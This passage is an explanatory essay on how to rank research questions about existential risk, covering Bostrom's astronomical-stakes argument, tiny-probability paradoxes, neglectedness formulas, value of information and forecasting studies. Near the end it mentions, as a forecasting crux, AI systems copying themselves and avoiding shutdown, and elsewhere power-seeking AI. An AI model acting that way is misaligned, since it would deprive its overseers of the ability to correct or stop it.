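Bostrom developed his argument about the stakes in papers of 2002, 2003 and 2013, starting from the number of people who could live if nothing goes wrong. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), he took the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, to contain about 10¹³ stars. He estimated that a civilisation with advanced nanotechnology could use the resources around each star to perform 10⁴² computer operations a second. A human brain performs perhaps 10¹⁷, so the supercluster could support about 10³⁸ simulated human minds at any one time. Each century of delay in settling it therefore loses about 10³⁸ potential lives.

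Bostrom also gave figures for readers who doubt that software can have a mind or that people will ever reach another star. Counting only biological humans, with 10 billion around each star, he got 10²³. His *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) gives a figure that assumes nobody leaves Earth. If the planet supports at least a billion people for another billion years, and each lives for about a century, 10¹⁶ people will live on it. He doesn't claim that any of these numbers is accurate, and the argument requires only that they be huge.

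He then assumes that these lives would be worth living, and that each counts for as much as a life today. Total utilitarianism is the simplest view on which this is true. It measures a future's value by adding up all the well-being in it. Many people reject it. On a person-affecting view, our obligations are to people who exist or will exist anyway, and someone who never exists loses nothing. Extinction would then be bad only because of what it does to its victims.

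Bostrom replied that extinction would still take an average of perhaps 40 years of life from each of the six billion people then alive. He put this loss in the same broad range as poverty, hunger and disease, and accepted that on these assumptions existential risk would be very important but would not outrank everything else. The total loss would be 240 billion years of life, or an expected 60 billion at the 25% probability he suggested in 2002. Someone who gives no weight to future generations could still rank the subject high if they accept a probability close to his.

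Bostrom also tried to justify the larger numbers to people with person-affecting views. Given how badly people forecast technology, he thought it unreasonable to put the chance that some people now alive will survive to share in the settlement of space below about 1%. If they could live for billions of years with greatly expanded minds, even a 1% chance might be worth an astronomical amount to them. This reply is weaker because it depends on a person's well-being continuing to grow with more years and resources. Bostrom himself noted that Bill Gates does not seem dramatically better off than many people with far less money. The reply also leads to different priorities. People alive today are ageing, so someone who wants them to reach that future has to care about speed as well as safety. They might fund research on ageing, or accept a somewhat riskier technology that arrives sooner.

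Discounting would also shrink the numbers. Bostrom says his conclusion could hold under some discounting of future goods, but it can't hold under much of the ordinary kind. At a constant 1% a year, a life 10,000 years from now counts for about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴ of a life today, so a century containing 10³⁸ lives would count for less than one life today. Utilitarians usually answer that economists have good reasons to discount money, which people can invest, but that none of those reasons applies to well-being itself, since pain is just as bad if it happens later.

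### Long odds and large payoffs

Bostrom concluded that utilitarians should aim above all to reduce existential risk, rather than to hasten space settlement, even though delay means the loss of so many lives. Suppose that the supercluster remains habitable for a billion years. A delay of 10 million years wastes 1% of that time. Avoiding that delay has the same expected value as lowering the risk that nobody ever settles the supercluster by one percentage point. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay that people could realistically cause or prevent would last years or decades, so even a slight effect on the probability of success outweighs the effect on timing. People often use the paper's title for the loss from extinction, so the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Astronomical waste* keeps that phrase for the loss from delay and suggests "astronomical stakes" for the loss from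 failure.

This comparison multiplies the value of an outcome by its probability. Many people think this method is unreliable when the probability is tiny. In 2013 Bostrom calculated that if 10¹⁶ lives are at stake, lowering the risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth 10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 100 million lives. Someone who accepts this has to prefer a one-in-100-million chance of preventing extinction to saving a million people for certain.

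*Pascal's Mugging*, a short 2009 dialogue by Bostrom based on an example of Yudkowsky's, shows where such reasoning can lead. An unarmed mugger promises Blaise Pascal an enormous reward tomorrow in exchange for his wallet today. Pascal thinks the man is almost certainly lying, but the mugger can always offer a larger reward. If the probability Pascal assigns to the mugger keeping his promise falls more slowly than the reward grows, handing over the wallet eventually has the higher expected value.

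Defenders of the argument reply that the probabilities in existential risk research needn't be so small. If a thousand researchers together lowered the risk by one percentage point, each would lower it by an average of one in 100,000. People wear seat belts even though the danger on a single drive is smaller than that. The reply is reasonable as long as someone can describe how the thousand researchers would lower the risk.

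Refusing to act on small probabilities also has implausible consequences, as Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas show in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*. They imagine a long series of gambles, each with a slightly lower chance of winning than the one before and a vastly larger prize. Anyone who thinks each gamble is better than the last must end up preferring a minuscule chance of an immense prize to a nearly certain good one. To avoid that, they must at some point refuse a larger prize, however large, because it is slightly less likely. The remaining option is to deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Philosophers haven't found a satisfying solution to this paradox.

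Another reason for caution is that the estimates themselves may be wrong. Sandberg, Ord and the philosopher Rafaela Hillerbrand pointed out that when a calculated probability of disaster is very low, the chance of a mistake in the theory, the model or the arithmetic can be greater than the probability itself. Sandberg describes how they applied this to calculations about particle accelerators, and it applies equally to a researcher's estimate that a project has one chance in a billion of saving humanity. Nobody can distinguish that chance from one in a trillion, or from zero, so a ranking of projects based on such numbers would mostly reflect errors in the estimates.

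### Whether a reduction in risk would last

Bostrom's argument also needs a humanity that survives the present danger to have a good chance of enjoying most of its long future. David Thorstad questions this in *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023). Suppose that each century people survive has value *v*, and that the risk of extinction is *r* in every century. The expected value of the future is then

*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*.

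If the risk is 20% per century, this comes to 4*v*, or four centuries' worth.

Suppose that people reduce this century's risk by a fraction *f*, from *r* to (1 − *f*)*r*, and that later centuries remain as dangerous as before. The expected value rises to *v*(1 − (1 − *f*)*r*)/*r*, a gain of *fv*. Even if people eliminated this century's risk (*f* = 1), they would gain only the value of one century, because their descendants would face the same danger in the next.

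In this model, the higher the risk per century, the less valuable it is to reduce this century's risk. Lowering it by one percentage point gains 0.01*v*/*r*, which equals a century's value if the risk is 1% per century, and a twentieth of that if the risk is 20%. Many people study extinction because they think humanity is in great danger, but if they believe the danger will last indefinitely, they have less reason to expect an astronomical benefit from making one century safer.

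The usual reply is that humanity is passing through what Carl Sagan called a time of perils, and that it will become much safer if it survives. Suppose the risk is *r* in this century and a much lower *s* in every later one. The gain from the same effort is then *frv*/*s*. If the risk is 20% now and one in 10,000 afterwards, the gain is 2,000*fv*, two thousand times as much as before. Thorstad accepts the calculation but sees little evidence that risk will fall so far and stay low for so long.

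In 2002, Bostrom suggested one possible mechanism, arguing that superintelligence would help with many other dangers once people had survived its arrival. This forecast is speculative, and the astronomical version of the argument depends on it or something like it. If Thorstad is right, the stakes are still large by ordinary standards. Cutting a 20% risk by a tenth would be worth a tenth of a century of everybody's well-being. But reducing the risk would no longer automatically take priority over every other good cause.

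### From an important risk to an important question

Even if the argument succeeds, it supports work on every existential risk at once. Replicators, engineered viruses and hostile superintelligence all threaten the same future, so the size of that future can't be a reason to prefer one of them. People can rank the risks by probability, but to rank questions they also need to know what an answer could change.

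The stakes of a question depend on how much research on it can be expected to lower a risk. The research has to produce an answer, someone able to act has to use it, and their action has to work. Suppose, as an invented example, that a study of a very probable danger has a 10% chance of producing an answer, that a government would have a 10% chance of acting on that answer, and that acting would lower the risk of extinction by one percentage point. The expected reduction is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01, or one in 10,000. A second study concerns a danger with a probability of only one in 1,000. If astronomers are certain to answer the question, and governments are certain to use the answer to halve the danger, the expected reduction is one in 2,000. The second study is five times as valuable, although the danger it concerns is much less likely to kill everyone.

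Bostrom reasoned somewhat like this about asteroids in 2002. He thought an impact was very unlikely, but he recommended extra funding for programmes that search for dangerous asteroids, because people could counter some of the lesser risks fairly cheaply.

### What one more researcher adds

In a footnote to the same paper, Bostrom compared existential risk research with efforts to promote world peace. He considered both worthwhile, but argued that a million dollars could make a vast difference to the amount of research on existential risks, while the same sum spent on peace "would be like a drop in the ocean". He was comparing the effect of an additional million dollars, so peace could still be the more important of the two.

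In *How to choose a research topic*, an interview with the ethical careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Sandberg explained why small fields might have this advantage. Pioneers make rapid progress because they solve the easiest problems first. Later researchers face harder problems and need longer training to reach them, so the same effort often achieves more in a little-studied field. He added that the field had "better matter too", because anybody who looked into algorithms for sharpening pencils could revolutionise the subject and nobody would care.

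He had other rules of thumb for finding such fields. One was to ask what takes up a large part of human life. People sleep for about a third of it, yet he found very little research on how to improve sleep. Another was to bring in methods from other fields, as FHI's members did when they applied mathematics and statistics to parts of ethics that most ethicists couldn't handle. He also suggested listing the topics one knows in a table and looking for combinations that nobody is studying.

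Effective altruists later combined the three conditions in a formula. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a mathematician at FHI, presented it in a 2016 talk called *Prospecting for Gold*, in roughly this form:

(good done ÷ % of the problem solved) × (% of the problem solved ÷ % increase in effort) × (% increase in effort ÷ extra person) = good done ÷ extra person

Stakes are the good done by solving 1% of a problem, answerability is the percentage of the problem that 1% more effort would solve, and neglectedness is the percentage by which one more person would increase effort. Multiplying the three gives the good that one more person would do, because the percentages cancel. Suppose that solving 1% of a problem is worth 1,000 units of good, that 1% more effort solves another 0.1% of it, and that the field has 20 people. One more person would increase effort by 5%, so they would do 1,000 × 0.1 × 5 = 500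 units of good.

Writing the terms out makes double counting easier to notice. Someone who calls a question important partly because few people study it, and then credits it again for being neglected, has counted the same fact twice. Because the terms are multiplied, a very low score on one condition can also cancel high scores on the others. 80,000 Hours' *How to do important research* gives the example of a perpetual motion machine, which would solve the world's energy problems but isn't worth working on because we have good reason to think it impossible.

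How much neglect matters depends on how quickly returns diminish. Suppose that progress in each of two fields equals *k* ln *E*, where *E* is the number of people working in the field and *k* is the same for both. One more person then adds about *k*/*E*, which is 0.1*k* in a field of 10 people and 0.001*k* in a field of 1,000. The larger field would need a hundred times the stakes to be an equally good choice. A 1% increase in effort produces the same progress in both fields, but one more person is a 10% increase in the small field and a 0.1% increase in the large one.

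Cotton-Barratt expected the chance of solving a problem of unknown difficulty to grow roughly with the logarithm of the effort spent on it. Before work begins, a solution may seem as likely to take between 10 and 100 years of labour as between 100 and 1,000, or between 1,000 and 10,000. Each tenfold increase in effort then adds the same amount to the chance of success, so each extra year of work adds less than the one before.

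But the hundredfold advantage depends on that curve. If progress grew with the square root of the number of people, the advantage would be only tenfold. In some sciences, the first ten researchers achieve almost nothing because they can't afford the equipment, and adding an eleventh doesn't help. The logarithm also gives no sensible value for a field with nobody in it, since ln 0 is minus infinity. This is a problem for an institute that was looking for exactly such fields. In practice, people have to count some related work as effort already spent.

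A question can seem much more or less neglected depending on which research is counted. In 2003, few people studied the dangers of molecular manufacturing, but thousands of chemists and materials scientists were learning how to control the arrangement of atoms. Whether CRN's subject was neglected depends on how much of that research would help to answer CRN's questions.

A head count can mislead for other reasons too. 80,000 Hours observes that global health has powerful funders and plenty of researchers, but the problem is so large that more effort in areas such as malaria nets still helps. Researchers also differ more than a head count shows. 80,000 Hours notes that the top 0.1% of papers get about 1,000 citations, while the median paper gets about one. It suggests that someone who moves from a field where they are average to one where they are near the top tenth could increase their expected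 impact more than tenfold. For a small group, members' abilities may therefore matter as much as the number of people already in a field.

### Fields that are empty for good reason

A sceptic can argue that neglect is evidence against studying a question. Researchers want to make discoveries, so if a subject looks important and nobody studies it, the most likely explanation may be that people who know more have already judged it hopeless. By this reasoning, chemists ignored self-replicating assemblers because they thought the idea was hopeless, just as engineers ignore perpetual motion.

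In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Sandberg gave a related warning about questions that remain unsolved despite plenty of effort. He thought such a problem was more likely to be very hard, or ill-posed, than to have been approached in the wrong way, which would leave an opening for someone else. An ill-posed problem has no single answer as stated. His example was the "war on cancer". President Nixon thought he was declaring war on one problem, but researchers gradually learned that cancer was many problems with no common cure. The interviewers mention "solving consciousness" as another case. For such questions, a long record of failure is a reason to break the problem into parts or leave it alone.

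The sceptic is right that neglect isn't a sufficient reason to start work, but this objection doesn't always remove the advantage of an empty field. Suppose that nine out of ten important-looking empty fields are hopeless, that the tenth has the hundredfold advantage from the hypothetical case, and that work in the crowded field is sure to make some progress. Choosing an empty field at random still has a tenfold expected advantage. A researcher may be able to do better than that by exploring for a few months and dropping the fields that look hopeless.

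Researchers can also ask why a field is empty. 80,000 Hours lists reasons that have nothing to do with difficulty. Perhaps nobody can make money from the work, or its beneficiaries have no political influence because they are poor, foreign or not yet born. Few people may know about the problem, the subject may be too new or too applied to bring prestige, or the question may fall between academic disciplines. If one of these reasons explains the gap, newcomers can be more hopeful. 80,000 Hours also recommends checking answerability directly by asking how anyone would know if there were progress.

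Existential risk has several of these features. Bostrom argued in 2002 that reducing it is a global public good. Everyone benefits, including people who contributed nothing, so each person and country has an incentive to leave the work to others. Most of those who would benefit haven't been born and can't pay or vote. We should therefore expect too little research even if the questions were easy.

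The public goods argument explains the neglect of the whole subject better than the neglect of any particular question in it. It doesn't explain why chemists stayed away from assemblers, since a working one would have made its owner very rich. The sceptic's explanation is more plausible there, and someone who wants to study the dangers of assemblers needs an independent reason to think they are possible. The direct check is also harder to pass than it looks. If a group works on preventing extinction and humanity survives, its survival is no evidence that the work succeeded. The group has to look for more immediate signs of success, such as a concept that other researchers adopt or an estimate that survives criticism.

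### Taking human enhancement off the agenda

FHI also used these considerations when it moved away from the ethics of human enhancement around 2010. From 2006 to 2008 it had taken part in ENHANCE, an EU-funded project in which Oxford studied ways to improve memory, attention and other mental abilities. Bostrom and Ord had also devised a reversal test for people who oppose raising a human trait such as intelligence. Anyone who would also oppose lowering it needs to explain why its present level is best, since they may simply be attached to the way things are.

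Besides the topic's lower expected impact, Sandberg's second reason for the move is that the academic debate had largely settled down. Philosophers hadn't reached a consensus, but they had taken up a number of fairly fixed positions. The questions were still open, but another paper had become less likely to change anyone's mind.

The subject was also no longer neglected, partly because FHI researchers had helped edit volumes that became standard reference works. Sandberg describes this as typical of the institute, which tried to find an overlooked topic early, show that progress was possible, attract good people to it and then move on. An ordinary academic department with a reputation in a popular field would have had good reason to stay.

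Some narrower questions were still worth pursuing. Sandberg and colleagues at the neighbouring Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics studied the use of drugs to strengthen or weaken romantic attachment. Few ethicists had written about it, and new results on the neuroscience of pair bonding gave them evidence to use. In 2014 Bostrom and Carl Shulman asked how much people could raise intelligence by selecting among embryos. The paper's subtitle, *Curiosity or Game-changer?*, refers to the stakes of the technology, which the debate over whether enhancement is permissible had mostly left open.

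## What an answer is worth

Stakes, neglectedness and answerability help a researcher compare topics, but they don't show how much a particular answer is worth. Decision theorists measure that by the value of information, the expected improvement in a decision from learning something before making it. This equals the expected value of the best choice a person could make after learning the answer, averaged over the answers they might get, minus the expected value of the best choice they could make now. It is zero if they would make the same choice whatever the answer.

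### One decision, worked through

A hypothetical funder can pay for preparations for AGI or for nanotechnology, but not both. The funder gains 100 if the technology they prepare for arrives first, and nothing otherwise.

Suppose a funder must back either AGI or nanotechnology, and gains 100 if the one they back arrives first and nothing otherwise. If they think AGI has a 60% chance of arriving first, backing it has an expected value of 60 and backing nanotechnology has an expected value of 40, so the best choice now is worth 60. If they knew which technology would come first, they would gain 100 every time. Perfect information is therefore worth the difference, 40, and the funder should never pay more than that for a study of the question.

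Researchers make mistakes, so suppose a team gets the answer right 80% of the time, whichever technology is going to win. The chance that the team names AGI is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2, or 56%. If it does, the funder should use Bayes' theorem to raise the probability of AGI to 0.48/0.56, about 86%. If the team names nanotechnology instead, the probability of nanotechnology rises from 40% to 0.32/0.44, about 73%. In both cases the funder does best by following the team. Since the team is right 80% of the time, the expected value is 80, which is 20 more than without the study.

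Now suppose the funder starts out 90% confident that AGI will come first. Acting at once is worth 90. If the team names AGI, the funder becomes 97% confident and backs AGI. If the team names nanotechnology, the funder's confidence falls to 0.18/0.26, or about 69%, and the funder still backs AGI. Neither result would change the choice, so the study adds nothing and would waste the funder's time even if the team worked for free.

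The study still makes the confident funder's beliefs more accurate. One way to score a forecast is to square the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. The confident funder can expect a score of 0.090 without the study and 0.075 with it.

| | AGI 60% likely to be first | AGI 90% likely to be first |
|---|---|---|
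| Value of the best choice now | 60 | 90 |
| Added by perfect information | 40 | 10 |
| Added by a study that is right 80% of the time | 20 | 0 |
| Expected squared error without the study | 0.240 | 0.090 |
| Expected squared error with the study | 0.156 | 0.075 |
| Expected information from the study, in bits | 0.27 | 0.10 |

Ranking studies by accuracy can therefore put them in the wrong order. A cheaper team that was right only 65% of the time would give the less confident funder about 0.06 bits, less than the 0.10 bits the better team gives the confident one. But the cheaper team's work would add 5, while the better team's would add nothing. If *p* is the funder's confidence in the favourite, then with these payoffs a study that is right a fraction *a* of the time adds 100(*a* − *p*) when *a* is greater than *p*, and zero otherwise.

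Payoffs also affect what an answer is worth, although they don't change how much anyone learns from it. For example, backing nanotechnology might gain 300 if it came first and nobody else had prepared for it. The confident funder would still choose AGI today, because the expected gain is 90 for AGI and 30 for nanotechnology. But if the team named nanotechnology, backing it would be worth about 92 and backing AGI about 69, so the funder would switch. With this payoff, the same study adds 6 to the funder's expected gain, even though its error rate hasn't changed.

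Hedging, by contrast, reduces the value of the study. If splitting the money gained 70 whichever technology came first, the less confident funder could get 70 without the study, which would add only 10.

A small research group finds it harder than the funder to calculate what an answer is worth, because somebody else usually makes the decision. CRN wanted to know when the first nanofactory would open. An accurate date would have been very useful to an official who intended to prepare only if the machines were less than ten years away, but useless to one who had already decided to prepare or who would ignore the subject regardless. To value the question, CRN had to guess how close such officials were to changing their minds.

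The arithmetic also assumes that only the funder learns the result. A funder acting alone can ignore an unhelpful study, so the study's value, before subtracting its cost, can't fall below zero. If other people can act on the result too, it can do more harm than good, a risk Bostrom calls an information hazard.

### Considerations that reverse a conclusion

The funder has a fixed list of choices and one unknown. FHI was looking for crucial considerations, which can upset the whole calculation. In *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy* (2014), a talk at an effective altruism conference in Oxford, Bostrom illustrated them with a hiker who has a map and compass and is working out the exact heading and how much water to pour away to lighten the load. The hiker then notices that the compass magnet has come loose, which makes the careful work on the heading worthless because the needle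 could be pointing anywhere.

Bostrom said that for a utilitarian, such a discovery radically changes the expected value of pursuing some high-level goal, like getting a technology developed sooner. He also thought it useful to collect "components", intriguing arguments or facts that change nothing alone but might in combination with others.

Sometimes one crucial consideration reverses another, and a third reverses the conclusion again. Bostrom called such a sequence a deliberation ladder. His main example, which draws partly on Drexler's *Engines of Creation*, is the question of whether to give nanotechnology research more funding:

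1. Fund it, because it could improve medicine and manufacturing and provide clean energy.
2. Don't fund it, because armies or terrorists could use it to make new weapons of mass destruction.
3. Fund it, because if the technology is possible then somebody will almost certainly develop it, and irresponsible developers would make the risks greater.
4. Don't add funding, because the responsible developers are already ahead. More money would only get them there sooner, with less time to prepare.
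5. Fund it as heavily as possible. Hardly anyone will prepare seriously until a massive project is under way, and a project that starts earlier will take longer because it starts from a lower level of technology. Starting now therefore gives people the most time to prepare.
6. Oppose the funding, because superintelligence should come first, as Bostrom had argued earlier. Surveillance of everyone might also remove the danger, so it too should come before nanotechnology.
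7. Don't oppose it. Nanotechnologists would dislike their opponents, and other scientists might consider them anti-science. A small group can do more by befriending the researchers and encouraging safeguards.

Bostrom saw no reason to think that the ladder ends there. Several steps rest on checkable factual claims. The fifth depends on the claim that people don't prepare for a technology until a big project exists, and a historian could check how often that has been true. But someone who is convinced by the sixth step would oppose the funding whatever the historian found. For that person, the historical study is like the 80% study for the confident funder.

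The more steps a ladder might have, the less anyone should trust the advice at their current step. Suppose five steps remain undiscovered and each has a one-in-five chance of reversing the advice. The chance that today's advice matches the advice at the end is (1 + 0.6⁵)/2, or 54%, barely better than a coin toss. With the funder's payoff of 100 for a correct choice, discovering the next step would add less than 3, while discovering the last one after the other four would add 20. If real ladders are like this, a little more thought adds very little, and most of the benefit comes near the end.

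Bostrom thought that deliberation ladders trouble thoroughgoing utilitarians more than people with ordinary ambitions. Billions of people have tried to have a healthy family and a successful career, and they have learned a lot about what works. Most of what a utilitarian cares about lies in a distant future that nobody has experience of. It is also unclear how to apply utilitarianism to a universe that may be infinite. If humanity is approaching a turning point, there may also be special opportunities to influence the future that people have only begun to notice.

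Such reasoning can make even small good deeds look doubtful. Bostrom imagined a secretary in Oxford's computer science department who saves everyone time by setting up a mailing list. If the main effect is to bring dangerous AI slightly closer, the secretary may have made the world worse in expectation. Bostrom guessed whether the world would benefit from more or less of various things, but said he couldn't tell for economic growth.

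His advice was mostly to slow down. People who suspect that they have missed something should avoid irrevocable actions and pay for more analysis. They should also change their plans less than a striking new argument seems to warrant, since another argument may soon reverse its conclusion. He suggested giving other moral theories some weight, as if each had delegates in a parliament in proportion to its probability. Someone whose altruistic plans keep reversing might meanwhile attend to nearer, more ordinary goals.

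### Searching for what nobody can name

Calculating the value of information requires a list of possible answers, the probability of each, and some idea of how one would respond. Nobody can supply these for a consideration nobody has thought of, but a group can still look where discoveries seem likely. Bostrom's slides for the talk list areas that might contain undiscovered crucial considerations, including infinite ethics, the possibility that we live in a simulation, extraterrestrials, and insect sentience. There are so many insects that, if they are sentient, the effect of our policies on them might outweigh the effect on humans.

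A group can also ask how often searches for unknown considerations have succeeded. In 2022, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell who later helped lead Open Philanthropy, accepted that such searches might be the most valuable activity of all. But based on their record, he guessed that creative people would do more good by working on important questions they could already state.

Karnofsky's examples were about AI, which he considered the most important cause. One question was how difficult it will be to make advanced AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. If research showed that this was extremely hard, funders could spend heavily on persuading governments and companies to coordinate, and if it showed otherwise, they could help the most careful developers get ahead. Another question was what technical result would deserve a billion-dollar prize. These questions are actionable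 for the funder in the worked example because different answers lead to different uses of money. Karnofsky estimated that fewer than 20 people across all organisations were working full-time on such questions.

Karnofsky had several reasons for expecting less from the search for unknown ideas. As far as he could tell, effective altruists had identified all of their revolutionary ideas very early. Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* appeared in 2003, eight years before effective altruism had a name. Karnofsky knew of no comparable discovery in the previous decade, although the people who had made the earlier ones were still looking, and he suspected that they had already found the easy ones.

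He also argued that if advanced AI is likely to transform the world this century, handling it well is a good plan almost regardless of what else turns out to matter. A wiser civilisation with safe AI could deal with a newly discovered problem better than we can. He compared this to a person in mortal danger, who should try to survive even if they might later discover better goals in life.

The historical record is weaker evidence than it looks. An idea usually seems revolutionary only after people have reorganised their work around it, which can take years, so by 2022 a consideration published in 2015 might not yet have seemed as revolutionary as *Astronomical Waste*. Karnofsky's argument from AI doesn't have this problem, but it depends on a forecast, and a consideration that undermined that forecast would be the kind Bostrom wanted people to look for.

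In practice the two approaches overlap, since Karnofsky expected that work on known questions might reveal new considerations. Following his advice on choosing a question is also a low-effort way to gain information. He suggested that someone curious about a question read enough to start, then set aside a day and see whether they manage two hours of solid work. If they do, they could try to spend four weeks on it, with about 60 hours of focused progress as the test. He thought most people would give up early and lose little by trying.

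### When the answer arrives

Most discoveries give the world an answer it would eventually have had anyway. So in the last chapter of his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom treated a discovery as moving the arrival of information to an earlier date, according to Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 29* (2015), a summary for an online reading group. The value of a discovery is therefore the value of having the answer earlier.

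If a mathematician proves in 2030 a theorem that someone else would have proved in 2060, the contribution is having the proof thirty years earlier. Bostrom thought that for many questions in mathematics and philosophy, having the answer earlier makes little difference. A participant in the reading group recalls that Bostrom quotes a colleague's joke that the Fields Medal shows the winner was capable of doing something important and didn't. These questions can also wait because people or machines of the future will probably be better at answering them. The proofs by AI systems that alarmed the Fields medallists in 2026 fit this prediction.

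Other questions have a deadline. Knowing how to control a superintelligence may be worth a great deal before anyone builds one and nothing afterwards. If an answer that arrives in time is worth 100, and a researcher's help raises the chance of that from 70% to 75%, the researcher's work is worth 5. This is far less than the full value of the answer, but still much more than the value of solving a problem that could have waited.

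The timing argument changes what counts as neglect. A question that nobody is working on today is not neglected if enough people will take it up before anyone needs the answer.

In a 2014 essay on the timing of work against existential risk, Ord pointed out that starting immediately isn't always best, because people see a danger more clearly as it approaches and can aim their work better. But work that sets the direction of a field, improves researchers' skills or brings in new people is more useful early, because all later work benefits. Recruiting a colleague ten years before a danger arrives may add ten years of work, whereas recruiting one in the final month adds almost none. Deciding which questions matter helps set a field's direction, so on this reasoning it is among the things to do first.

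The computer scientist Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese company Baidu, thought it was far too early to work on hostile AI. In an interview quoted in Grace's summary, he compared it to overpopulation on Mars, which might be a serious problem in hundreds of years but which nobody can work on productively now. One member of the reading group found this partly reasonable, since it is hard to make a machine safe before anyone knows how it will work. But Martian colonists would see overcrowding coming, whereas the moment when useful work on AI becomes possible might be hard to recognise and might come too late. A researcher who postpones a question therefore needs a way to tell when to return to it.

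### Putting a price on research

Few people have tried to use numerical estimates to calculate the value of research on global dangers. Barrett (2017), in *Value of GCR Information*, proposed a method for global catastrophic risks, a wider category than existential risks that includes any event that would do great harm to civilisation worldwide. Barrett avoided the usual method of expressing all outcomes in money or another common unit, because published estimates of the value of preventing a global catastrophe run from $10 billion to infinity.

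He looked instead at how much each measure lowers the annual probability of catastrophe per dollar. Research is worth funding if the best measure known afterwards, including the cost of the research, lowers the risk by at least as much per dollar as the best measure known before. For example, suppose the best known plan costs $10 billion and lowers the risk by one in a million. If research would reveal a plan that costs the same but lowers the risk by 1.5 in a million, a funder could pay up to $5 billion for the research, because even with that included, the new plan would cost no more than $10 billion for each one-in-a-million reduction.

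Barrett illustrated the method with two measures. Tracking and deflecting asteroids would cost $7.5 billion over 30 years. Storing a year's food for seven billion people would cost about $1.8 trillion, but it would help after an asteroid impact, a comet impact or a nuclear war. The risks were very uncertain. He put the annual probability of a catastrophic nuclear war between zero and one in 1,000, most likely about one in 10,000, and ran 10,000 simulations with values drawn from such ranges.

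Asteroid tracking lowered the risk about twenty times as much per dollar as storing food when the analysis excluded nuclear war, but storing food was about 2.5 times as effective per dollar when nuclear war was included. Someone who studied only asteroids would therefore have recommended the wrong purchase for a world that also has nuclear weapons. Perfect information was worth about $400 million without nuclear war in the analysis and $2 billion with it.

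The larger figure is easier to understand than the smaller one. With nuclear war included, there was a 20% chance that tracking was the better buy, so research could well have changed the decision. With nuclear war excluded, tracking came out ahead in 99.9% of cases. Information that almost never changes a choice should be worth very little by the usual definition, but Barrett states that his formula can give research a positive value even when the best measure stays the same. His dollar figures therefore don't measure quite the same thing as the funder's 40 and 20.

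Barrett presented the numbers only as an illustration. They are an upper limit, because no study removes all uncertainty, and they leave out pandemics, in which stored food would also help. The method assumes a single decision-maker with enough money to buy whatever is most cost-effective, but, as Barrett acknowledged, many agencies, charities and companies share these decisions, and each has a limited budget and other goals.

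### Questions that would change forecasters' minds

Another approach is to ask forecasters which answers would change their beliefs. Forecasting tournaments reward accurate predictions about events that judges can soon check, but most existential risks don't provide such events. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) suggested that tournaments could ask about short-term events that might lead to a distant catastrophe, and called for new kinds of tournament to advance long-term debates. That raised the problem of which events to choose.

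The Forecasting Research Institute tested a method for choosing priority questions between May 2022 and October 2023. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes interviews with three superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, and 21 experts on AI and existential risk. Each interviewee estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction, defined as a population below 5,000, by 2100. They then named events that they considered at least 10% likely and that would greatly change their estimate. A conditional tree is a diagram of such events that shows how much each one would raise or lower the chance of the final outcome.

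The researchers turned the results into 75 precise questions. Eight superforecasters estimated how likely the event in each question was and how their view of extinction would change if it did or didn't happen. The researchers then compared 13 of these questions with ten popular AI questions from two forecasting websites. They scored each question by the expected share of a forecaster's uncertainty about extinction that the answer would remove. Learning whether extinction happens would score 100%.

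Nine of the 13 interview questions scored higher than all ten from the websites. Among questions that would be settled by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative. The highest-scoring question overall, about whether AI causes large-scale deaths and people respond ineffectively, scored 6.3%, compared with 0.28% for the highest-scoring website question.

The factor of nine is very uncertain because only eight people rated the questions, and some of their estimates were snap judgements about unlikely events decades away. The websites' questions were also a fairly weak comparison, since they are chosen to interest users rather than to be informative about extinction. The result still suggests that popularity is a poor guide to how informative a question is. Even the best question would leave almost 94% of the uncertainty in place.

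The institute calls its measure "value of information", but it captures only the expected change in a belief, not the effect on a decision. By this standard, the 80% study has value for the confident funder because it provides 0.10 bits. McCaslin and colleagues hoped to make up for this by starting from an outcome that matters to policymakers. But an informative question may still be of no use to a policymaker who would choose the same policy under every likely answer.

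### How much of a disagreement a question can settle

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (2024) describes a related study that the institute ran in April and May 2023 with people who disagreed strongly about AI. Eleven participants were concerned experts and 11 were sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. For eight weeks they read, debated and looked for cruxes, or questions whose answers would change their minds. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the typical concerned participant spent 31.

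At the start of the debate, the median concerned participant put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 25%, and the median sceptic put it at 0.10%. At the end, the figures were 20% and 0.12%. Many participants said the debate wasn't why their estimates changed. Members of each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain much of the gap.

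One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI system had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself without help and avoiding shutdown. The researchers expected the answer to close about 5% of the gap between a typical pair of opponents, or 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points.

The laws of probability limit how much any one question can be expected to change a person's estimate. Their present estimate must equal the average of the estimates they would hold after each possible answer, weighted by how likely they think each answer is. A sceptic whose estimate is 0.12% and who considers an event 10% likely can therefore raise that estimate to at most 1.2% if the event happens. If they would raise it to 10%, they must think the event has at most a 1.2% chance. The researchers similarly point out that if one question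 could be expected to settle a large disagreement, the two sides would already disagree less.

The groups also wanted to know different things. The concerned participants' best questions were mostly about research on aligning AI with human goals, while the sceptics wanted evidence of lethal technologies or demonstrations of AI systems seeking power. *All forecasting is conditional forecasting*, an essay on LessWrong, suggests that comparing people's answers to the same conditional questions can miss the source of a disagreement, because people may use different concepts to understand the world. The study has some evidence of this. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, while the concerned group reasoned from the many species that died out after a more intelligent one arrived.

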